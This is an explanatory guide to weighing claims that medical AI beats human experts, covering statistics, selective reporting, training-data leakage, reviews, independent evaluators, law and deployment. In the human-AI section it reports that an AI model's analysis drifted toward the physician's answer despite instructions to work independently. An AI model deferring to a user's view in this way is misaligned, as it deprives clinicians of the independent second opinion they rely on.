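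In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) recommend fitting a curve to the experts' points rather than averaging them, using methods medical statisticians already use to combine studies of a test. They cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI had used simple averages. When they reanalysed a skin cancer study with 22 dermatologists, the dermatologists' curve had an AUC of 0.97 and the AI's had 0.94, which reversed the apparent ranking. They also reanalysed CheXNet, a pneumonia detector whose developers had reported a significant win over four radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.77. The radiologists' was 0.73, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.83, which is wide because it also treats the radiologists as a sample.

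Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the experts' data points off published charts by eye, and a fitted curve can extend beyond the range in which experts work. Their figures are stronger evidence that simple averages are misleading than that dermatologists outperformed the AI.

An AI and human experts can use the same named threshold but differ in how readily they call a case positive. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared AI and radiologists on 959 patients, counting a scan as positive if it was rated 3 or higher on the standard five-point scale. The radiologists had 96.0% sensitivity and 20.9% specificity, and the AI had 91.3% sensitivity and 37.2% specificity. Those differences were significant, but the two AUCs, 0.763 and 0.739, were not significantly different. Much of the apparent difference in skill may be a difference in how readily each side rated a scan 3 or higher.

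A fairer method is to match operating points, as in the 200-scan example, but separately for each expert, and then average the differences in sensitivity. In PI-CAI, at the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%, the AI found 6.8% more of the significant cancers, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*. Picking the threshold on the test cases slightly overstates the AI's performance, though, because nobody could have known that threshold beforehand. A buyer should set the threshold on some of its own past cases and measure performance on others.

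### How often imaging papers may be wrong

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) estimated how many claims of better performance could be due to chance. They examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours) had tested for statistical significance. These claims compare AI methods with each other rather than with doctors.

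For each paper that gave enough detail, the team calculated the probability, given the reported scores, that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the first. A p-value, by contrast, assumes from the start that there is no difference. For classification, the calculation needs both methods' accuracies, the number of test images and the share of images that both methods got right. Subtracting that share from each method's accuracy gives how often only that method was right, which is the information a paired test uses.

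Papers rarely report that share, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five types of model on 12 other imaging tasks. With the median estimate of 67%, the probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. The calculation covered only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers.

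For accurate methods, the estimate is probably too pessimistic. If two methods are right on 90% and 89% of images, they must both be right on at least 79%, so 67% is impossible. In such cases the team used the nearest possible value, here 79%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real methods often do. With 500 test images, the usual number in these papers, the formula gives a 31% probability of a false claim if both methods are right on the same 79% of images, and about 16% if they are both right on the same 87%. Both probabilities are well above 5%, so the main conclusion holds for a lead of one percentage point, which was typical.

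An average score can also hide where a lead comes from. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* examined ten public AI leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner's lead was too small to matter, inconsistent across tasks or dependent on a single dataset.

### How many cases and how many experts

Before a study starts, researchers should decide on the smallest lead that would matter and recruit enough cases to have a good chance of detecting it. According to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, they typically aim for at least an 80% chance, though some plan for a larger lead because they can't afford enough readers or cases. For an AI and one expert on the same cases, a useful rule of thumb is:

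cases needed ≈ 8 × share of cases on which only one is right ÷ lead²

If exactly one of the AI and the expert is right on 25% of cases, a study needs about 200 cases to detect a 10-point lead (8 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²) and about 800 to detect a 5-point lead. For a claim about sensitivity, only positive cases count towards these totals. The emergency study had 76 patients. If its disagreements were like the invented split of 15 to 6, that was enough to reliably detect a lead of about 17 points, but not the 12-point lead it found.

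The number of experts needs its own calculation. If experts' scores have an SD of 10 points, a sample of 16 experts gives their profession's average to within about 5 points, and a sample of four gives it to within 10 at best. The cases add further uncertainty. When experts are expensive, it is usually better to have more of them read fewer cases each than to have two read every case.

Testing a claim about one group of patients requires enough cases from that group. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) asks makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on scans to include enough cases from each important subgroup to calculate a confidence interval for it. By the rule above, a study with 200 patients, 30 of them elderly, could detect a 10-point lead overall, but among the elderly it could detect only a lead of about 26 points or more.

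## Finding what was left out of the report

Selective reporting means publishing the tests, measures or settings that favour a claim and leaving out the others. It can happen at any stage between planning a study and announcing it. A significance test doesn't correct for it, because the test allows for luck only in the results that researchers report. If a team tries ten versions of a system and publishes only the best one's score, the p-value is too small, even though the paper's calculations are correct.

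| Stage | What may be missing | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Studies in which the AI lost | Trial registries, for registered studies with no results |
| Settings | Models, prompts and thresholds that scored lower | The methods section, for how the team chose the settings |
| Measures | Measures on which the experts led | The results, which should cover every measure in the methods |
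| Subgroups | Groups of cases on which the AI did badly | Group totals, which should add up to the whole |
| Experts and cases | People or cases removed before the analysis | The numbers recruited and the numbers analysed |
| Wording | Limits and caveats | The abstract and press release, read beside the results |

Much of this is innocent, since engineers are supposed to try several prompts and keep the best. It becomes a problem when they use the same cases to choose a prompt and to measure how good it is.

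Some omissions don't matter. The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues covered 79 emergency patients, three more than the Science version. The percentages show that without those three, o1's correct triage diagnoses fell from 52 to 51 and the better physician's fell from 43 to 42, so the AI's lead stayed at nine patients. The same check takes a few minutes for any study that exists in two versions.

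### Picking the best of ten

Suppose ten configurations of a system all have a true accuracy of 80%, the same as the experts', and a team tests each one on 100 cases. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100). The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the team can expect its best configuration to score about 86%. If the team reports only that score, the AI will seem to beat the experts by about six points.

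| Equal configurations tried | Apparent lead on 100 cases | Apparent lead on 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The table assumes that the configurations make their mistakes independently, but versions of one system usually fail on many of the same cases. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the six points shrink to about four. Significance tests don't detect the problem unless the team corrects for the number of attempts. A single configuration that equals the experts has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. With ten independent configurations like this, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

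The last row has a real-world example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites research by Singh and colleagues on companies that test many variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark. In the best-known example from that research, Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

How much this selection matters depends on the size of the lead. Microsoft reported the best of five MAI-DxO variants, but on 304 cases that kind of choice typically adds less than three points, and the lead over the physicians was 66 points. Selection matters far more for a lead of five points, or for a result like ARTEMIS's second place, which came from the better of two configurations with one scored run each. A team can easily correct for selection if it kept some cases out of the choice and runs the chosen configuration once on them. In the example above, the score then falls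 back to about 80%.

A single unusual dataset can also account for an entire lead, as *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* often found. A reader who has the score for each dataset can check for this by leaving out one dataset at a time and seeing whether the lead remains.

### Test cases in the training data

An AI can also score well because its training data included the answers. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include the test cases. A similar mistake occurs in imaging research when scans of one patient end up in both the training set and the test set.

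Suppose an AI can solve 60% of a set of cases without having seen the answers, and experts can solve 65%. If a fifth of the cases were in the AI's training data and it has memorized all their answers, it will score 68% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%) and appear to outperform the experts.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat a test score as the sum of a system's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Leakage is part of the bias, so adding more cases from the same source reduces the noise but not the bias. They cite documented leaks in GPT-4, Llama 2 and other leading models. They also expect easy questions to leak more often than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less. The journal cases used to test medical AI are an exception because they are both hard and widely published.

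The usual check for leakage is to compare scores on cases published before and after the model's training data ends. When Brodeur and colleagues did this for o1-preview, it scored about six points lower on the later cases. Their percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −10 to +23 points. The check found no clear sign of leakage, but it could have missed a large effect. In the Science Media Centre roundup, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey concluded from it that leakage was unlikely, though only a prospective study could rule it out. That conclusion relies slightly too much on the date check. The study's stronger evidence against leakage comes from six cases that had never been made public and from the hospital's own patient records.

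Comparing dates also assumes that old and new cases are equally hard. Having some experts do both sets would show whether they are.

Evaluators have other checks, each with a gap:

- They can give the model the first half of a case and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, the case has leaked. If it doesn't, the model may still remember the diagnosis.
- They can alter a detail that ought to change the answer. A model that still gives the published answer is probably remembering it, although it may just have missed the detail.
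- The developer can search the training data for the test cases. Outsiders can't, because, as Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London says in the same roundup, the training data is a trade secret.

If the system can search the web during the test, its training date offers no protection. Someone then has to read the search log.

### What the systematic reviews found

Several reviews have counted how often comparisons of AI with clinicians have such weaknesses. The two best known are *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) and *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Both cover studies up to June 2019 of deep learning systems, which learn the important features directly from raw images. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between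 generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covers language models and other generative AI.

| Review | Studies | Main weakness | AI against clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 82 | Only 25 used outside data, and 14 of those tested both sides on the same sample | About equal in the 14 |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 81 | 58 at high risk of bias | 61 abstracts called the AI at least comparable |
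| Takita and colleagues | 83 | 63 at high risk of bias | No significant difference overall, but AI worse than experts |

In the 14 best studies, Liu and colleagues estimated that AI had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for health professionals. When a study gave several results, they used the most accurate one, which may also have inflated these averages somewhat.

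If AI and clinicians were about equal, abstracts should report the AI doing worse about as often as they report it doing better. Nagendran and colleagues counted 23 abstracts that called the AI superior and two that called it not superior. This could be because studies with unfavourable results went unpublished, because abstracts were worded generously, or because many teams tested the AI on images from the same source as its training images, which tends to inflate its results. The counts can't separate these explanations, but each is a reason not to accept a single abstract's claim without checking it.

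None of the 23 abstracts that claimed superiority mentioned that prospective trials were still needed. Seven of the 81 papers claimed that doctors could already use the algorithm in practice, but only two of those had tested it prospectively in a real clinic. The median study compared its algorithm with four experts. Only four of the 81 papers made their data public.

The same review describes a randomised trial that shows why the missing caveat matters. An AI for childhood cataracts had made the right diagnosis in 98% of cases in an earlier test. In the trial, with 350 children at eye clinics in China, it was right in 87% of cases, compared with 99% for senior consultants. The accuracy of its treatment recommendations fell from 93% to 71%.

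Takita and colleagues rated 76% of studies of generative AI as being at high risk of bias, mainly because test sets were small and only the developers knew what the training data contained. Nagendran and colleagues had found a similar share, 72%, five years earlier.

Newer reviews of narrower fields are mixed. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* covers only cancer systems tested on outside data. Of its 56 studies, 40 compared a system with clinicians only, and the average was 12 clinicians per system. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* covers 27 studies of AI that detects swelling of the optic nerve. Most fell short of reporting standards, and only three formally collected data on patients' ethnicity, so for nearly all of these systems nobody can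 check whether they work less well for some ethnic groups.

Reviewers sometimes look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its size. If small studies with poor results were never published, the plot is lopsided. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* reports no significant sign of this (p = 0.22), but its comparison with clinicians rests on four studies, so few that a funnel plot can hardly reveal anything.

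### How "superhuman" left the title

Brodeur and colleagues titled their December 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Science published the paper in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Science Media Centre and epocrates cite it under the shorter title.

The preprint also used the word "superhuman" in its abstract and conclusions, and claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". Its results didn't support that, since the AI's lead on the six older cases wasn't statistically significant. epocrates quotes a more limited sentence from the published version, that language models "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". This claim is about tests, which the researchers had measured. "Superhuman" suggests that the AI exceeded the limit of human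 ability, but the emergency experiment compared it with only two physicians.

Carneiro called the first sentence of the press release too optimistic because it said the AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions", when the task was to write a second opinion from the notes. He thought the rest was careful about whether the AI was safe or competent in real care, but many readers and some reporters stop at the first sentence.

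### Registration, checklists and shared data

Researchers can make selective reporting much harder by registering a study, which means depositing a dated plan before the test. A useful plan names the version of the system, the threshold, the main measure, the experts and the analysis. Anyone can then compare the plan with the paper.

Registration fails if nobody compares the registered plan with the report, or if the plan is vague. "We will compare accuracy" leaves the team free to choose a threshold later. Registration is also weak for studies of old records, because a team that already holds the records can run the AI first and register afterwards. An outside party can guard against this by withholding the correct answers until the team has filed its plan.

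Reporting standards list what a paper should disclose. CONSORT-AI covers trials, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which are the source of most claims in medicine that AI outperforms experts. The STARD-AI protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, gave an expected publication date of the third quarter of 2021, but the guideline came out in 2025, after researchers had moved on from image classifiers to chatbots.

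*STREAM (ChemBio)* has some of the most useful items against selective reporting. It recommends that developers report the number of runs, representative scores such as the mean, and results under alternative conditions. They should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. When details are too dangerous to publish, developers should show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement.

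Following these standards doesn't guarantee a good test. STREAM explicitly covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a team could follow it perfectly and still compare an AI with the wrong experts, though readers could then see that it had. The standards also leave gaps. *A Guide to Medical AI Reporting Guidelines* notes that medical AI has no universal guideline, and STREAM doesn't cover cybersecurity, though its developers think it would be fairly easy to extend.

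Drogt and colleagues wrote *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* to supplement these standards. It is meant for authors, journal editors and peer reviewers, who can still change a title or abstract before publication. They have much less control over press releases and none over vendors' brochures.

Releasing the results for every case is a stronger remedy, because outsiders can then redo the analysis with another threshold, measure or subgroup. Esposito and Zhang argue, however, that publishing test items makes a benchmark less useful over time, because the items end up in training data, whereas publishing the procedures makes it more trustworthy. Patient privacy is another obstacle. Researchers can avoid most of both problems by publishing a table that lists each case's ID number, its subgroup, and whether the AI and each expert got it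 right. The table contains no test content that a model could memorize, and it is enough for a paired test.

### Evaluators who are free to publish

An outside evaluator can find what a developer omitted from its report if the developer lets it investigate and publish its findings. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators assess safety rather than claims that AI outperforms doctors or lawyers, but the terms of the agreements are a useful model for anyone commissioning an independent test.

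Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

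| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto for Anthropic | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information |

The embedded assessments that outside groups conduct at OpenAI are narrow in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot by a team of six. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these terms with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.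 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the terms fall short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Every evaluator should want this right, because it lets readers know what the evaluator had no chance to examine.

Anthropic's terms look stronger on access, but the gap is smaller on publication, because a company that can redact may not need a veto. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a METR review from before the new arrangement. Anthropic had said publicly that AI sped up its research significantly but did not double its speed. METR, which could read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had written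 in the private version that its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, so its public wording was accurate and defensible. But the wording was also uninformative, and only someone who had read the private report could tell. Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence.

A hospital or law firm that pays for an outside test can write better terms into the contract: no veto, a fixed limit on any delay, a visible mark wherever the vendor has removed something, and the right to describe what the evaluator couldn't see. It's also worth copying Anthropic's conditions that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

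### What the law requires

In the United States, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission decides how much evidence is enough based partly on the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement says tests prove something, the advertiser must have those tests.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained any lawyers. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. It had to notify past subscribers and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The company was claiming at least parity with human lawyers, but it gave no human baseline for the comparison.

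Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss, because the developers had built the underlying model to classify academic writing. The settlement requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for such claims when it makes them, and to keep that evidence. Workado didn't compare its product with people, but the same mistake is common in comparisons between AI and people, since a vendor can easily quote a figure from one kind of case as if it covered all of them.

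Because both companies settled, no court ruled on how good a comparison with experts has to be. The FTC acts after customers have paid, and it can pursue only a few companies. Buyers can apply these cases by asking a vendor what evidence it held on the day it first published its claim.

### When the missing result favours the AI

Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. A researcher who picks the worst of ten equally good prompts lowers the score by the same six points, and one who tries a single careless prompt may lower it further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that a low score may reflect the model's limits, weak efforts to get its best performance, or safeguards that interfered with its answers. It also cites developers who compared their new models with competitors' outdated scores.

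The most common reason a report understates AI's ability is that it tested old models. On the five patient-management cases in the o1 study, GPT-4 scored only eight points above physicians with their usual resources, while o1-preview beat them by about 50. A paper that tested only GPT-4 could have reported that language models were little better than doctors at managing patients, and the release of o1-preview in September 2024 would have made that conclusion obsolete. Takita and colleagues stopped collecting studies in June 2024, so their finding that AI trails expert physicians describes models that few hospitals would buy today. Journals add to the delay. The o1 study took 16 months to get from preprint to Science, and delays like this cause more trouble in forecasting.

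The choice of measure can make an AI's headline result look worse as well as better. Mass General Brigham announced that every language model in Arya Rao's study failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses in more than 80% of attempts. In the o1 study, the AI's list contained the right diagnosis in 78.3% of the published cases. Both results can be true, because an appropriate list presumably has to be right as a whole, while the second measure requires only one correct entry. The cases and models may also have differed.

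When an AI fails a test, the result is evidence about one model with one set of instructions. If the researchers publish the prompts and scoring rules, anyone with access to a current model can repeat the test, often for a few dollars. If they don't, their claim that AI can't do the task is as hard to check as a vendor's claim that AI does it better.

### What to ask the vendor for

A buyer will rarely get everything, so it makes sense to ask for the most informative documents first.

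1. The results for every case, with names removed: the correct answer, the AI's answer and score, each expert's answer, and the subgroup. With this table, a buyer can recalculate nearly every figure in the paper and many that the vendor left out.

2. The test plan, with proof of its date and a list of later changes. If there was no plan, the buyer should treat the result as a promising first finding that needs a second test.

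3. A list of every model, prompt, threshold and measure the vendor tried, including those it abandoned, signed by someone responsible. The buyer can't verify the list, but a vendor that gives a false one in writing takes a legal risk.

4. Any report by an outside evaluator, in full, with the contract terms on payment, redaction and publication.

5. The source of the test cases, where and when anyone published them, the end date of the training data, and the results of any leakage checks.

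6. The numbers of experts and cases at each stage, from recruitment to analysis, with a reason for each exclusion. The checklist by Wei, Paskov and colleagues covers the details of the human baseline.

7. The exact version, prompts and settings used in the test, and how they differ from the product on sale.

8. A completed reporting checklist, such as STARD-AI for a diagnostic tool. Its main use is to show quickly which of the other documents don't exist.

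## Deciding whether and how to deploy

Even a vendor that provides every document a buyer asks for may have tested its system only on other people's cases. The buyer has to find out whether the system works on the buyer's own cases, and then whether using it improves anything. It makes sense to start with tests that can't hurt anyone. The numbers below are rules of thumb.

| Step | What it can reveal | Cases needed | Who signs off |
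|---|---|---|---|
| External validation on past cases | Whether sensitivity and specificity hold locally | 100 to 200 positives, about 1,000 negatives | Head of the department that would use it, and whoever controls the records |
| Silent trial | Late or missing data, the number of flags, how early they come | Enough live cases to include about 100 positives | The same head, with IT and safety staff |
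| Limited or randomized trial | Whether people decide better and outcomes improve | Hundreds of decisions for speed or accuracy, often tens of thousands of people for rare harms | An ethics committee in medicine; senior management and affected clients elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Decline over time, effects of updates, changes in staff habits | About 50 known positives per check | One named person who can switch the system off |

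### Past cases, then live ones

External validation means testing a system on data from a place or period that had no part in building it. A well-known warning about skipping it is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical records software company, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, and many American hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of stays and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its flags were false alarms.

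Wong and colleagues also counted how often the model's flags could have given doctors new information. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. It raised nearly 7,000 flags, or about 38 for each patient who might have benefited. Any buyer can do the same count on its own records, and the result is often more useful than the AUC.

However, past records are more complete than live ones. A laboratory result that reached the doctor at noon may look in the old record as if it had been available all day, and clerks may have added a diagnosis code after the patient went home. A silent trial avoids this by running the system on live cases without letting its output affect any decision. The number of cases it needs is the number of positives wanted divided by the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, 100 positives take 10,000 cases, or 50 days for a hospital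 that reads 200 scans a day. A week is enough to learn roughly how many flags staff would receive.

Before testing an AI system silently, with its output hidden from the radiologists, the hospital should decide what to do when the system flags a dangerous condition that staff missed. One solution is to have someone review the flags after the radiologist has recorded a decision, but soon enough to call the patient back. This lets the trial affect some patients' care, but it would be hard to defend leaving a cancer untreated to protect the data.

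### What each error costs

Once a buyer has local figures, it can compare the AI with its experts by what their errors cost. With p as the base rate:

expected loss per case = p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

In the running example at a base rate of 1%, the AI's expected loss is 0.001 times the loss from a miss plus 0.099 times the loss from a false alarm. For the experts, the two multipliers are 0.002 and 0.0495. The AI therefore raises 49.5 extra false alarms for each extra patient it finds, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

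The break-even ratio falls to 4.5 at a base rate of 10%. It also falls to about 33 if experts become as reluctant to flag rare disease as the earlier estimate assumed. Doctors and patients, rather than the vendor, should decide whether to accept 50 false alarms to find one more cancer. Few people can assign a value to a missed cancer, but a group of doctors and patients can usually answer that question.

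Price can reverse the choice. Suppose a false alarm costs $200 and a miss costs $5,000, only 25 times as much. Errors then cost $24.80 per case with the AI and $19.90 with the experts. If the AI costs $2 a scan and an expert's reading costs $30, the totals become $26.80 and $49.90. If installation, checking and monitoring cost another $200,000 a year, that adds $20 a scan at a hospital with 10,000 scans a year, and the AI saves only about $3 a scan. A hospital with 3,000 scans a year would spend more with the AI than with the experts.

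Faster results are a reason to deploy an AI when waiting does harm, as it does for a suspected stroke, but they matter little for a contract that nobody will sign until next week.

The formula also treats all misses alike, which can hide the worst ones. In the example, the AI misses 10 of every 100 diseased patients and the experts miss 20. If two of the AI's ten are emergencies, each as harmful as 20 ordinary misses, and none of the experts' are, the AI's misses are equivalent to 48 ordinary misses and the experts' to 20. A buyer should therefore read every missed case from the validation, since there will only be a dozen or so, and give the serious ones their own weight in the formula.

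Before experts are tested, they need to know how heavily each type of error will count. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice, including how they would be scored. Radiologists who think false alarms are especially harmful will flag fewer scans. If the hospital then penalizes misses more heavily, their scores will be lower because they were working toward a different goal.

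### Alone, as a filter, as a second reader or as advice

A system that scores higher than the experts doesn't have to replace them. The table assumes 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the condition. A miss costs $20,000, a false alarm $200, an expert's reading $30 and the AI's $2. The table also assumes that the AI and the expert make errors independently.

| Arrangement | Diseased patients found | False alarms | Expert readings | Cost of errors per patient | Cost with reading |
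|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 80 | 495 | 10,000 | $49.90 | $79.90 |
| AI alone | 90 | 990 | 0 | $39.80 | $41.80 |
| AI as first filter, usual threshold | 72 | 50 | 1,080 | $57 | $62 |
| AI as first filter, lower threshold | 78 | 151 | 3,121 | $46 | $58 |
| AI as second reader, either can flag | 98 | 1,436 | 10,000 | $33 | $65 |

Using the AI as a first filter at its usual threshold finds less disease than the experts would alone, because both the AI and an expert must catch each case. If the threshold is lowered until the AI refers 98% of diseased patients to the experts, then under the bell curves assumed earlier, the experts read about 31% of the scans and find only two fewer diseased patients than if they read every scan. Using the AI as a second reader finds the most disease but saves no expert time.

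In practice, readers make some of the same errors, so the second reader would find fewer than 98. The "AI alone" row also omits the cost of any findings on the scan that the AI was not asked to look for.

Hospitals can give AI different roles in different cases. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Chatbots that talk to patients need another kind of supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Mo, a chatbot for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

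The fourth arrangement, advice, isn't in the table because arithmetic can't predict it. The result depends on when people take the advice.

### Why a person can make a better AI worse

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, an expert is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. In every 100 cases, they disagree on 26 on average, with the AI right in 18 and the expert in eight. An expert who sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision therefore has to pick the right side in more than 69% of disagreements to do better than the AI alone. Experts who always keep their own answer are right 80% of the time. Settling disagreements by coin toss would raise that to 85%, and always picking the right side would raise it to 98%.

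There is a lot to gain from combining people with AI, but only if the people can tell when the AI is wrong. Most experiments suggest that they aren't good enough at this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and 0.46 better than people alone when people were stronger.

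In one of those experiments, participants judged hotel reviews and pictures of birds. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. It was also 73% accurate on the birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

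Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision. Newer trials with doctors have had mixed results.

| Trial | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| ALLIANCE, 2026, 82 physicians | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

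*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the first trial, in which some physicians received GPT-4 to use as they liked and barely improved. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of cases, but with a version of GPT-4 built to compare its own diagnosis with the physician's and point out where they differed. Physicians improved by 7 to 10 points. The AI alone still scored highest (87%, or 90% according to the paper's abstract), but the difference was not statistically significant. Careful design seems to recover much of the benefit missing from the first trial, although comparing two trials can't prove that.

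Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the AI saw the physician's answer first, its analysis appeared to drift towards that answer, despite instructions to work independently. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report that this influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI commit to an answer before showing it the physician's.

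The report that certified diagnostic software saved time but did not reduce errors compared with ordinary searching is based on the ALLIANCE trial, described in a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published rheumatology cases. Half of the physicians used a language model called Prof. Valmed and took 94 seconds per case, while the others took 206. Yesil Science reports that the two groups were right 22.2% and 23.3% of the time before consulting anything, so the software and ordinary searching each raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

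The software alone was no more accurate than the doctors who searched for themselves, so there is little reason to expect doctors to do better with it. The test also had only three cases, so a score of 33.3% could mean that the software solved one of them every time and the doctors followed its answers. A buyer has more reason to worry about overconfidence, because doctors using the software were on average 57% confident in answers that were right 33% of the time.

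People can err by trusting an AI too little or too much. The transplant symposium's report also describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI beat 78% of them on AUC, yet they did no better on average with its help because they gave its advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong advice. Telling staff to trust the system more would help the first group but harm the second. Some of this literature is also weaker than it appears. Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 of 39 studies claiming to show biased decisions had given participants enough information to support the claim.

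Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA in August 2026 that once AI is consistently better than physicians, keeping humans in the loop to correct errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulations, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

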